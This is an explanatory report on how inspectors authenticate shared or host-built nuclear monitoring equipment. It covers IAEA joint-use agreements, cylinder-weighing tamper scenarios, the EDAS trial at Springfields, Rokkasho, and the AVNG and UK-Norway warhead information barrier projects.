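The IAEA assumes that an adversary knows everything about the monitoring system except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably obtain a copy to practise on. It also assumes that the adversary can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages, and can tell from electromagnetic emissions when an instrument is taking a measurement. Unless the agency's director general orders otherwise, inspectors have to treat their partner in a joint-use agreement as a potential adversary of this kind. Tolk and Zendel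 report that frustrated partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They reply that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data.

### What a joint-use agreement settles

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department has to approve each agreement to share equipment, under a policy that took effect in April 2006. The operator may own the equipment, but once the IAEA has authenticated it and applied either its own seals or seals that both parties share, the operator can open it only with an inspector present. IAEA staff maintain the parts that security depends on. They also have to approve any software update, and usually install it themselves. The secret keys stay inside a sealed enclosure.

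The agreement in effect puts an instrument that the host supplied under the monitor's control. A host would not accept this for an instrument that measures warheads.

Shared equipment can be awkward to repair, because if an instrument fails at night, the operator may have to wait for the IAEA before anyone can open it. Tolk and colleagues say that every system needs a recovery plan for re-establishing its authenticity if somebody may have compromised it. A large enough change to the hardware or software can also require a new vulnerability assessment, since the old one didn't cover the changed system. The agreement should specify who will do the calibration and routine maintenance, so that the parties don't have to argue about it after a breakdown.

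The parties also have to agree on who sees the data, and when. The IAEA normally withholds its readings until the operator has declared how much material it has. Suppose a container holds 2,000 kilograms but the shared scale reads 1,998. An operator that saw the reading first could declare 1,998 and leave two kilograms out of its accounts. The IAEA never shares some data, and it treats any data that leaves a sealed enclosure unencrypted as already shared. Waiting can be a problem for a plant that needs the scale's readings to keep running, and Tolk and colleagues say joint use may not be appropriate in that case.

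### Weighing a uranium cylinder

Enrichment plants process uranium hexafluoride as a gas and ship it as a solid in steel cylinders. Inspectors weigh the cylinders to check whether any uranium hexafluoride is missing. Each cylinder rests on load cells, metal blocks that deform slightly under weight. Gauges on the blocks turn the deformation into a small voltage, which electronics convert into kilograms. A cable carries the number to a computer, which subtracts the weight of the empty cylinder.

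Suppose a cylinder weighs 640 kilograms empty and should hold 2,200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. The operator has secretly removed 100 kilograms, so the cylinder now weighs 2,740 kilograms in total instead of 2,840. The operator could hide the loss at several points:

| Where | How the operator could hide the loss | What protects the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | Add 100 kg of something else | Cameras and radiation measurements |
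| Identity | Weigh a full cylinder under this one's barcode | Cameras and seals on the cylinders |
| Calibration | Set the scale to read 3.65% too high | Test weights under IAEA control |
| Cable from load cell to electronics | Raise the voltage slightly | Tamper-indicating conduit, or electronics next to the load cell |
| Electronics and software | Add 100 kg to every heavy load | Sealed enclosure, vulnerability assessment and a heavy test weight |
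| Cable to computer | Change 2,740 to 2,840, or resend an old reading | Digital signature with a time stamp |
| Empty weight | Declare 540 kg instead of 640 kg | Weighing the cylinder empty |

A false calibration is easy to miss because the empty scale still reads zero. A 1,000-kilogram test weight would expose it, because the scale would read about 1,036. But an operator who supplied the weight could bring one of 965 kilograms, and the scale would read 1,000. The IAEA therefore needs to own the weight or keep it under seal. The weight should also be about as heavy as a full cylinder, because doctored software might add the 100 kilograms only to loads above 2,000.

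The cable from the load cell needs the most physical protection, because the voltage it carries can't be signed until the electronics convert it into a number. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where long cables ran from the sensors to the electronics without tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe that shows whether someone has opened it. Correcting this took several hundred metres of conduit and a series of sealed junction boxes, which inspectors then had to keep checking. Much of this would have been unnecessary if the designers had put the electronics closer to the sensors. Once an instrument has signed its data, the data can travel over unprotected cables. At one installation, they travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

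Someone could falsify a cylinder's empty weight without tampering with any electronics. According to WNTI's *Standard for UF6 Cylinder Identification* (2021), the industry engraves this weight on the cylinder's nameplate, and engraves a new figure if sandblasting and repainting have changed it. A new figure is therefore not suspicious in itself, but a coat of paint would not explain a change of 100 kilograms.

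Inspectors can also compare the weight with other measurements. Smith, Nordquist and colleagues (2016), in *Field Trial of an Unattended Verification Station for UF6 Cylinders*, tested a station that combines load cells with radiation measurements and cameras. An operator who falsified the weight would have to make the radiation measurements and camera images agree with it.

Comparing measurements can help reveal falsification even when none of the data are authenticated. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors used the operator's paper chart recorders to follow the contents of 25 tanks. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) notes that the operator would have needed great effort to falsify several charts consistently by hand. A computer could probably do this easily for 25 digital records, so comparison is more useful today if the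 measurements come from separate systems.

### Equipment on its way to the plant, and back for repair

All of these protections work only if the scale was sound when the IAEA sealed it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues) examines what could go wrong before sealing and whenever the equipment leaves the plant.

Safeguards equipment is a small market, so an attacker at a supplier can often guess that the IAEA will be the customer. The anonymous purchases that Tolk recommends therefore offer much less protection. Suppliers may also buy components or software from other companies. Haddal and colleagues recommend that the IAEA's suppliers vet these companies, keep design files on computers disconnected from the internet, and leave out features the instrument doesn't need, such as Bluetooth. Switching such a feature off in software is less safe, because someone could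 switch it on again.

An independent team, from a different country's support programme than the one that developed the equipment, then looks for vulnerabilities. Using a second country gives the IAEA some protection against a developer that is hiding something. The agency typically also runs an unattended system at its headquarters for 90 days before installing it. This should reveal early failures and configuration errors, but a hidden function could be set to activate only after the test ends.

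Somebody could alter the equipment in transit, such as while it waits at customs. Haddal and colleagues suggest collecting it from the manufacturer or using a trusted carrier, and sharing little information about delivery dates. For software, the recipient can calculate a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with one the vendor sent separately from the software. If both came from the same website, an attacker who controlled the site could replace both.

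An instrument sent back to the vendor for repair is exposed to these risks again. A technician could fix the fault and alter something else, and the earlier review would not cover the change. Haddal and colleagues therefore recommend another vulnerability review after any modification. This rule is sensible but burdensome for software that needs frequent security patches. The IAEA must either install a patch at once and rely on unreviewed code, or wait for the review and leave a known vulnerability unfixed. Authorising new equipment can already take several years, so its security may be out of date by the time inspectors use it.

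### Copying the operator's data at Springfields

An operator may not want to give up control of an instrument it needs every day, but inspectors could receive a copy of the instrument's data instead. Sandia and the European Commission, whose Euratom inspectorate checks civil nuclear material in the European Union, developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) to provide that copy. EDAS is a small box on the cable between the operator's instrument and computer. It copies every byte that passes, adds the time, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors' computer.

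*Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, sets out what each party required. The inspectors wanted an exact and complete copy of the operator's data, with proof of where it came from. They also had to be able to interpret it, because even a perfect copy would mislead them if the operator had privately decided that "on" meant "off".

The operator's main demand was that the box never interfere with the plant, even if the box lost power or the inspectors tried to send a signal back through it. The designers put an electrical barrier in the box that lets signals pass from the operator's line to the inspectors but not the other way. The operator can check this barrier on the circuit board without trusting the box's software, much as the Soviet hosts could trust shielding without understanding CargoScan's computer. The operator also has the right to bypass the box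 completely, for any reason.

Euratom and Sandia tried EDAS at Springfields, a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in Britain. They installed two boxes at a portal where uranium hexafluoride cylinders enter and leave, one on a barcode scanner and the other on a scale. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that over nine months the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events, all of which matched the operator's records. The team could also combine the two streams into a fuller account of what had happened at the portal. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not disturbed the plant.

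The trial was a good test of whether the box copied data accurately and whether an operator could tolerate it. It gave little evidence about whether the weights were right, because the team compared the copies with the operator's records. If the scale had read 100 kilograms too high, the copies and the records would have contained the same wrong number.

It also exposed several weaknesses in the box, which are listed in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016). The clock reset whenever the power failed. The box couldn't detect when someone disconnected the operator's cable or sent data over wires in it that were supposed to be unused. Either would let an operator keep data from the inspectors, and detecting a disconnection is especially important given the right to bypass the box. The keys also needed a tamper-indicating enclosure.

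Sandia's next version had a battery-backed clock that should drift by less than three minutes a year. It could detect a disconnected cable and activity on the unused wires, and it destroyed its key within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering. The parts cost under $400 per box in batches of ten, so the hardware would be a small part of the cost of monitoring a plant. By December 2016, Sandia was in talks with companies that might sell it.

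None of these improvements protects data before it reaches the EDAS box. Ross and colleagues would ideally have run EDAS on the chip that takes the measurement, but this was not possible in the short term. They instead used the instrument's serial port, a standard socket for sending data, and recommended a short cable in protected conduit. In the cylinder example, EDAS would stop someone from changing 2,740 to 2,840 after the data reached the box. But a false calibration, a raised voltage or doctored electronics in the scale would produce a wrong weight, which EDAS would then sign. Its developers present it as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments, which seems right. Ross and colleagues also hoped to work with instrument manufacturers to move authentication closer to the sensor.

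### Sharing at scale in Rokkasho

The IAEA's largest experiment with joint use was at Rokkasho in northern Japan, a plant designed to extract plutonium and uranium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is roughly one percent plutonium, so the plant would extract about eight tonnes of plutonium annually. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so an error of just 0.1 percent in the plant's accounts could hide the loss of that much. Ehinger and Johnson report that the available measurements could not reliably detect such a loss. The agency therefore had to monitor the whole process continuously, with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras.

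An international forum of more than 50 experts, which Japan largely funded, studied the problem between 1988 and 1992. The experts preferred independent instruments but expected that limited money and space would sometimes force the IAEA to use the operator's.

The IAEA gave the most important equipment the most protection. On the 12 most important tanks, the IAEA and the Japanese authority used their own high-accuracy pressure instruments, which can determine liquid volume to within 0.05 percent. On another 80, they split the signal from the operator's pressure sensors and sent a copy to their own cabinets. When the operator calibrated the tanks, inspectors watched three rounds for the most important ones and at least one round for the next group. For the rest, they used the operator's calibration data.

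At the end of the process, load cells weigh each plutonium product canister empty and then full, with an error below 0.042 percent, so an operator could not declare a false empty weight undetected. Cameras identify each canister.

Even the independent pressure instruments depended on tubes that the operator had built into its tanks. In the tank used to measure incoming dissolved fuel, sheaths around these tubes trapped air bubbles and made the readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at considerable cost. This was an honest design error that no seal or signature would have revealed. The parties found it by testing the tank before the plant started handling nuclear material.

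Inspectors also share the operator's automatic system for taking samples from the tanks. The IAEA added equipment that tracks each sample bottle from the inspectors' laboratory to the tank and back, and confirms that the sample came from the right tank. According to NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator, the IAEA and Japan have jointly run the on-site laboratory since 2005. The planned back-up is the operator's laboratory. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* notes that this laboratory was not designed for safeguards and that authenticating the samples and procedures there is a challenge.

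Sharing equipment turned out to be difficult and expensive. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger 2010) reports that most of the joint-use systems originally had little or no authentication, and that adding it later raised costs significantly. The IAEA had also planned to share the operator's system for measuring drums of waste, but decided that authenticating it would cost too much. Instead, inspectors pick drums at random and measure them again with a gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes per drum. Remeasuring a random sample is often a good alternative to authenticating an operator's instrument, if inspectors can get to the items and there aren't too many.

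Ehinger and Johnson concluded that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment itself. They recommended independent systems wherever possible, but accepted that a plant's layout will always require some sharing. They give no cost figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the expense came from sharing and how much from adding authentication so late. However, they believe that early coordination with the developers could have avoided much of the retrofitting, which suggests that late planning caused a lot of the expense.

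### What authentication costs the operator

Authentication also burdens operators. Inspectors have to examine seals and tamper-indicating surfaces regularly, some of which can only be reached with scaffolding. Tolk and colleagues point out that employees have to leave their normal work to escort the inspectors, and that the visits can disrupt production. Operators are also no longer free to repair their own equipment quickly. In return, they don't have to pay to maintain the parts that only IAEA staff may touch.

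Tolk and colleagues recommend signing data close to the sensor, because this leaves fewer surfaces to inspect. They also favour equipment that detects tampering electronically, so that inspectors need to visit less often. If the operator agrees to a secure remote connection, the IAEA might install patches without sending anyone.

A remote connection saves the operator time but also gives an outside body a way into equipment at the plant. Ehinger and Johnson advise that the inspectors' data system should have no physical connection to the systems that run the plant, so that it cannot interfere with them. This separation would reassure an operator worried about sabotage or accidents. A host that suspected spying, as Iran did, would probably still object to the remote connection.

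### Newer plants

Some plants suit joint use better than others. In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) propose joint use for a Swedish plant that would seal spent fuel in canisters for permanent burial. The plant's cranes would record the weight and movement of each load, and the IAEA could use these records to follow the fuel. The operator is unlikely to consider the records sensitive. Accuracy matters a great deal, though, because nobody will be able to measure the fuel again once it is underground.

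The IAEA and Japan are applying the lessons of Rokkasho at J-MOX, a plant on the same site that will make reactor fuel from the recovered plutonium. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, with ownership and maintenance divided among the IAEA, the Japanese authority and the operator. A joint technical committee has met since 2006. It reviews the requirements, designs, tests and maintenance plans for shared equipment before the developers can move to the next stage.

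Early planning hasn't solved every problem. One of the operator's systems will measure plutonium left in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle it. Chew and colleagues reported in 2024 that the IAEA was still working out how to split that system's signals securely and authenticate the data. The IAEA had asked for American help to do this at a lower cost while keeping control of the authentication. In June 2026 the NMCC, the technical body that supports Japan's safeguards authority, still listed its support for the J-MOX safeguards systems as ongoing, more than 18 years after that support began.

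## Warhead-measuring instruments built by the host or by both sides

Inspectors have never measured the secret properties of a nuclear warhead under a treaty, but engineers have practised doing so in demonstrations and exercises. American laboratories showed Russian officials an instrument for this in 2000. A Russian laboratory built another, called AVNG, and demonstrated it to American observers in 2009. Britain and Norway designed one together. In each case the host supplied or controlled the instrument, whereas under the INF Treaty the inspectors brought their own.

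At Votkinsk, the Soviet side could shield whatever it wanted to hide and let the Americans X-ray the rest. Shielding doesn't work this way for gamma-ray measurements of plutonium, because the same spectrum that shows a warhead's plutonium to be weapons-grade also shows its exact composition. A host would much rather have that spectrum recorded in its own machine than in a rival's. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, adds that the host's nuclear facilities have their own safety, health and security rules, and therefore assumes that the host will provide the equipment even when the two sides develop it jointly.

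### From a secret spectrum to a row of lights

All three projects relied on attributes, which are properties that a declared item should have, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. According to *Measurement for Warhead Authentication* (2017), a good set of attributes distinguishes warheads from other objects without revealing anything sensitive.

Suppose the two sides agree that an item must contain plutonium, that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1 (which counts as weapons-grade), and that it must hold more than two kilograms. In simplified form, the instrument then works as follows:

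1. A germanium detector records the gamma-ray spectrum. Software finds the peaks that are characteristic of plutonium and works out the ratio from their sizes. Here it is 0.07, and plutonium-240 makes up 6.6 percent of the plutonium.
2. Neutron counters measure the neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240. From these the software estimates that the item contains 231 grams of plutonium-240.
3. The software divides 231 by 0.066 to get a total of 3,500 grams.
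4. A separate computer or circuit compares the results with the agreed thresholds and passes on three yes-or-no answers.
5. Three lights turn green.

The monitor can't tell from the lights whether the item holds 2.1 kilograms or 3.5, and can learn little from them about the instrument. An honest host expects green every time, so a machine that always shows green looks the same as a working one.

A cheat could also be subtler. An item with one kilogram of plutonium, 17.2 percent of it plutonium-240, should fail on both the ratio and the mass. But if doctored software reported 6.6 percent, the 172 grams of plutonium-240 would imply a total of about 2,600 grams, and that one false number would turn all the lights green.

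Even if the green lights are accurate, they don't prove that the item is a warhead, since a large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass. Specialists use the term "initialisation problem" for the difficulty of showing that the item first presented is the declared weapon. An alternative, described by Kouzes and colleagues, is to compare the item with a template, which is a recorded measurement of a known item. But the monitor would then need some other reason to believe that the known item was a real warhead.

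### The Los Alamos demonstration of August 2000

American laboratories built an instrument to measure secret American plutonium, to show how inspectors could check the secret plutonium in the planned Russian store at Mayak. They invited a Russian delegation to see it. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001) records that the Russians watched it measure a plutonium pit, the core of a nuclear weapon, on 16 August 2000.

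This made the Americans the host. According to White's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012), they wanted to show that an instrument could measure a classified component without revealing its secrets, and to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such an instrument.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories built it for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It tested six attributes in about an hour:

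| Attribute | Condition for a green light |
|---|---|
| Presence | The gamma-ray spectrum has plutonium's characteristic peaks |
| Isotopic ratio | Less than 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Chemically separated before 1997 |
| Form | Not plutonium oxide |
| Symmetry | Each of eight banks of neutron detectors reads within 15 percent of their average |

A mechanical iris in front of each gamma-ray detector kept the count rate constant, because a high rate could have been a clue to how much plutonium was inside. Small computers analysed the data, and another computer compared the results with the thresholds. A watchdog circuit protected the data, as in the design for Mayak.

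The instrument also had an open mode, in which visitors could see its data. *Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2000) explains that a security shell that is always closed is difficult to authenticate. The Americans first used open mode to measure two unclassified samples, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Finally, they let the Russians choose one of the unclassified samples to measure again in secure mode, and the Russians chose the oxide. This was a useful test because the oxide should have turned at least one light red, so it would have exposed a machine that always showed green.

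After the Americans shut the instrument down, the visitors could examine it up close and question the engineers. But they had to trust that the software matched the Americans' description and had no hidden switch. White reports that the United States certified the instrument for its own facility and documented it "as if" Russia were going to authenticate it. He considers the demonstration very successful, which seems right for the first objective, but the second remained largely untested.

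### Why authentication has to start with the design

American authentication specialists were less impressed with the instrument. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) wrote in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that the United States still lacked a prototype that a monitor could authenticate, and that earlier systems set no precedent for accepting one that couldn't be authenticated. The computers in the August demonstration ran MS-DOS, which Geelhood and colleagues thought so complex that a monitor would have almost no chance of noticing if someone had corrupted it.

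They were writing about the equipment Russia was expected to build for Mayak, where the Americans would be the monitor. They argued that if a monitor can't establish that an instrument is credible, using it means taking the host's word about the instrument, and it would save money to take the host's word about the plutonium instead.

Their remedy was complete openness about all hardware and software, combined with a design that left few places to hide anything:

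- **Unused sockets.** The builders should connect unused input lines to electrical ground, so that nobody can send a trigger signal through them.
- **Spare memory.** The memory should be no larger than necessary, since unused space could hold hidden software or data.
- **Wiring.** Printed circuit boards are better than hand-wired ones, which inspectors would have to trace wire by wire during a short joint visit.
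- **Operator controls.** A host could trigger a hidden switch by how long it holds down a button. Even a container's bar code or weight could carry a signal.
- **Software.** The host should hand over the source code, the compiler and the build instructions. The monitor's engineers then compile the program themselves and check that it exactly matches the one in the instrument.

The guidelines also ask for records of where the builders bought every component, including lot numbers. For any chip custom-made for the instrument, the monitor should receive the layout, the manufacturing masks and data from the production run. Designers may sometimes have to choose an older, simpler processor.

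A monitor can't easily get any of this once the host has finished the instrument. If there is no source code, the monitor's engineers have to reconstruct it from the compiled program, which Geelhood and colleagues expected to be hugely expensive. Purchase records can't be recovered if nobody kept them. If the host agreed to replace a badly chosen component, it would have to certify the instrument again. Tolk warns that random selection is no longer possible once the instrument has measured a sensitive item. The monitor may be left with only a brief joint inspection of an instrument that wasn't designed to be inspected.

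Kouzes and Fuller proposed a scale of five authentication levels, from 0 to 4. The level an instrument reaches depends heavily on its builder. An instrument stays at level 0 if, for example, its builder provides no design documents and doesn't let the monitor join design reviews or watch a full test. They preferred level 3 for monitoring equipment. An instrument can reach a high level only if the monitor gives the builder its requirements before development starts.

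Between 2005 and 2008, an American team built a measuring system that used commercial hardware and software wherever possible. According to White, the team reasoned that many scientists already knew these products and that neither the host nor the monitor was likely to have tampered with them. But the system ran on Windows XP, with a script that imitated a person using the keyboard and mouse. Its start-up disc held about 400 megabytes, while each computer in the 2000 instrument had used software that would fit on a floppy disk. White concludes that commercial products made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

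### AVNG, the Russian-built instrument

AVNG began in the Trilateral Initiative, the effort to put surplus weapons material under international inspection. In June 1999, the Americans demonstrated an uncertified, unauthenticated first prototype at Los Alamos. American, Russian and IAEA experts then worked on the initial design of a Russian version. The United States paid for the Russian version, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*).

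The designers had to satisfy a host and a monitor who cared about different components. *The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the Trilateral Initiative* (MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, 2001) says that the host depends most on the parts that stop secrets from getting out, such as the shielding and the barrier in front of the lights. The monitor depends most on the analysis software, which is so large and complex that someone could quite easily hide a little extra code in it. The monitor also benefits from a barrier on the input side, because the host presses the buttons. The paper suggests putting the analysis computers in smaller enclosures, sealed by the monitor, inside the host's shielded cabinets.

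Like the American instrument, AVNG had an open and a secure mode, but it had a better way of ensuring that it behaved the same in both. Its control computer received signals showing whether the item was classified and controlled how much was displayed. A separate measurement computer did the analysis and could not receive information from the control computer. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that this kept the measurement computer from behaving well in open mode and differently in secure mode.

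The separation blocked an obvious way to trigger a hidden switch, but the measurement computer still received the radiation data. Doctored software could in principle have recognised the few known test sources by their radiation and given false results for everything else. Testing with sources the host had never measured would have made this harder.

### Three days in Sarov

The American observers who came to Sarov in June 2009 knew AVNG's design and earlier test results well, but they never entered the room where it was operating. They sat in a conference room outside the secure area, connected by telephone. Russian operators ran the tests in the morning, and in the afternoon the Americans watched the video with Russian experts there to answer questions.

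The Americans therefore had to authenticate the video as well as the instrument. Each morning, they handed over an object that the Russians couldn't have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it in the recording. They also phoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. These checks are good evidence that a video isn't an old recording, but they can't show what is inside the machine.

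The test plutonium was better protected. It came from Mayak, and another Russian institute measured it and sent the data to the United States, where analysts confirmed that the results agreed with the certificates. The institute sealed the containers before shipping them to Sarov, and the participants checked the seals during the demonstration. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report measurements of three plutonium sources, which should have given these lights:

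| Source | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

All of them gave the right pattern, as did an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. At one point the observers chose which source the operators would measure. At another, they asked for a calibration with an empty container in place of the one holding the calibration sources, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

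On the third day, the operators measured the source with the ratio of 0.25 in open mode. Its container had a groove that marked it as unclassified, so they filled in the groove, removed the external screen, closed the doors and measured it again in secure mode. Because this source should turn two lights red, the test gave some evidence that secure mode didn't approve everything. The operators then opened doors, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and AVNG shut down as designed.

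A fourth source had a mass of two kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, almost exactly at both thresholds. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it in the demonstration, so the results provide little evidence of how AVNG handled close cases.

The Americans also had to trust that the machine in the video contained the hardware and software they had reviewed. Thron and colleagues mention random selection of electronic modules only as something the design might make easier. They conclude that confidence has to come from many layers, such as known designs, seals and tests.

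### What the AVNG participants criticised

Luke, an American participant, wrote that joint measurements of plutonium standards gave the monitor some confidence but were "not the ideal solution". He also thought the project had taken much too long. The experts had met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but so many people left that the work fell behind. Luke attributed part of the delay to budgets and policymakers. He still considered AVNG proof that adversaries can design an instrument together, if they are willing to put in a great deal of work.

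*Joint Development* (MacArthur, 2011), written by a Los Alamos participant, separates two questions a monitor has about an instrument: "Could it work?" and "Is it working?" Designing the instrument together helps the monitor's engineers answer the first, because they understand what it can do, but doesn't directly help with the second, which concerns the particular machine in front of the warhead. MacArthur warns that joint development can create a false sense of security. The American observers at Sarov probably faced this risk, since they had spent years on the design and recognised every component on the screen.

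He also found true collaboration on building an instrument difficult. One side could watch the other build it, receive an identical copy or build one itself, but AVNG was mostly a joint design that a Russian laboratory built. Smith and MacArthur call it "jointly developed", but they also describe it as a way for the United States to explore the advantages and disadvantages of joint development.

### The British and Norwegian information barrier

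Britain and Norway went further towards building an instrument together. In 2007 they began the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so British experts could share nothing about warhead design, even in confidence. The partners therefore worked only with information that was safe to share, which had the advantage that Norway could know as much about the instrument as Britain did.

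Britain and Norway each built a prototype to a design they had agreed on (Høibråten 2011, *NWS and NNWS*). Each was a small, battery-powered unit made from inexpensive commercial components and connected to a gamma-ray detector. In a 2009 exercise, British inspectors used the system while monitoring the dismantlement of a mock Norwegian bomb. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium, and a green light meant that the "fissile material" was present. The Norwegian hosts controlled the equipment and the measurements.

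The partners later developed a version for real plutonium. It tests whether the share of plutonium-239 is high enough to count as weapons-grade, and does not measure mass. They tried it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, Scotland, in autumn 2012. After improving its accuracy, they tested it again on internationally recognised standards in 2014. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) adds that the partners wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. They wanted to see whether one version would be easier to authenticate.

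A December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment showed that knowing the instrument wasn't enough to establish trust in it. Britain now played the host and Norway the inspector. According to a UK government presentation (2012), the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but agreed to random selection of the equipment and an inspection to confirm that it was as described.

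The Norwegian inspectors' problems came from the instrument's surroundings. For security reasons, the hosts would not discuss how they had built the warhead container, and they gave little information about the room where the detector would stand. The inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts would "spoof" the measurement, and the exercise ended without a suitable inspection plan. Their worry was reasonable, because a detector can't easily distinguish plutonium in a container from plutonium hidden behind a wall. Geelhood and colleagues had recommended shielding the detector or controlling which radioactive sources were in the room, but inspectors can't check either precaution without information about the room.

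Norway and the United Kingdom stress that their information barrier is a research tool and would be hard to use in the field. They describe authenticating equipment and maintaining custody of it as elaborate and time-consuming. They also distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating, and warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two.

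### Later exercises and research

At a British and Norwegian workshop in December 2011, delegates from twelve non-nuclear states and the United States agreed that instruments both sides could trust still needed major development. Between 2013 and 2015, students from six countries, including Russia and the United States, took part in exercises on how inspectors gain or lose confidence. More recently, Mayhew and colleagues ran a simulated negotiation over warhead verification with 25 participants from nuclear and non-nuclear states. These events probably taught people more about negotiating and inspecting than about whether a particular instrument deserved trust.

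Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) later studied the published British and Norwegian algorithm in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*. Reistad's employer, Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, had taken part in the original project. Norwegian scientists then tried the method on spent reactor fuel (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021).

A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publication list, *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, includes a January 2026 paper on finding tampered gamma-ray detectors by "differential fuzz testing". In this test, engineers feed two devices the same large set of unusual inputs and compare their responses. It could expose a detector altered after manufacture, but it would miss a hidden function shared by both detectors, because they would respond alike.

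## Electronics designed to be inspected

To find a hidden function that every copy of an instrument shares, engineers have to compare the instrument with a description of what it should do. Brotz proposed in 2019 that the host and monitor make this comparison at every stage of development.

The design process begins with a list of requirements that both sides have agreed on. If the list is specific and complete, it rules out any function that isn't on it. Engineers then turn the requirements into an instrument in several stages. After each stage, inspectors compare the new output with the previous stage's output, which they already trust, to check that it has all the agreed functions and no others. If it passes, they can use it to check the next stage.

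### From a requirement to a circuit board

Brotz uses a printed circuit board as his example. Suppose the board has to count pulses from a neutron detector for 100 seconds and turn on a green light if there are more than 1,000. The inspectors would check it at four points:

1. An engineer draws the circuit, with a timer, a counter, a comparator and a light. The inspectors compare the drawing with the requirements. If it included a memory chip, they would object, because nothing in the requirements involves keeping old counts.
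2. Software converts the drawing into a netlist, a list of the components and the connections between them. The inspectors check that the netlist describes the circuit in the drawing.
3. An engineer lays out the board, deciding where each component goes and where the copper tracks run. The inspectors work out the connections from the layout and compare them with the netlist, which would reveal an extra track.
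4. A factory makes the board and attaches the components. The inspectors compare it with the layout, by eye or with X-rays.

The inspectors could also compare the finished board directly with the requirements, and they might have to if one side had built it alone. Brotz expects this comparison to be harder and to leave more uncertainty.

He calls checks like these four "functional comparisons". A netlist looks nothing like a drawing, and two engineers could lay out the same netlist differently, so the inspectors have to work out what each output does. In an exact comparison, they only check whether two things are identical. For example, they can compare the software in an instrument with a trusted copy, bit by bit or by hash, and reject it if a single bit differs.

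Exact comparison is very reliable because nobody has to understand the software. But if the trusted copy contains a hidden function, every instrument that passes will contain it too. A functional comparison can find such a function, though it always leaves some doubt. Inspectors can easily confirm that the light turns on at 1,001 pulses, but showing that the circuit never does anything else is much harder because they have to consider every input it might receive. Brotz adds that some tools for functional comparison are still being researched and others don't exist yet.

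It therefore makes sense to do the functional comparison once and rely on exact comparisons afterwards. After inspectors have compared an instrument's machine code with its source code, the machine code can serve as the trusted copy at every later inspection. A finished board can also serve as a reference, although it is harder to show that two boards are identical than that two files are. *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of this kind on a handheld radiation detector, in which non-destructive tests of one unit would provide a baseline for checking copies in the field.

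### How often inspectors would be wrong

Brotz recommends measuring the error rates of functional comparisons. A method's sensitivity is the share of faithful outputs that it correctly accepts, and its specificity is the share of altered outputs that it correctly rejects. (In medicine, a positive result usually means that something is wrong. Here it means that the output matches.)

Brotz suggests that two organisations, perhaps from different countries, could run blind tests on each other's work. Suppose one prepares 100 board layouts, 50 faithful to their netlists and 50 with something added or removed. The other, without knowing which are which, accepts 48 of the faithful layouts and rejects 45 of the altered ones. That gives a sensitivity of 96 percent (faithful layouts accepted) and a specificity of 90 percent (altered layouts rejected).

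If all four comparisons had a sensitivity of 96 percent, an honest board would pass all of them without a false alarm about 85 percent of the time. False alarms are a nuisance, but the parties can investigate them. Low specificity is more dangerous, because a cheat needs to get an alteration past only one comparison and would choose the weakest.

The measured specificity also depends on which alterations the first team thought of. A method that catches 90 percent of random changes might catch far fewer of those made by someone who knows how the method works.

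Brotz and Hymel (2016) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* that the processor is often the most complex part of an instrument. Much of the research has therefore tried to simplify the processor or do without it.

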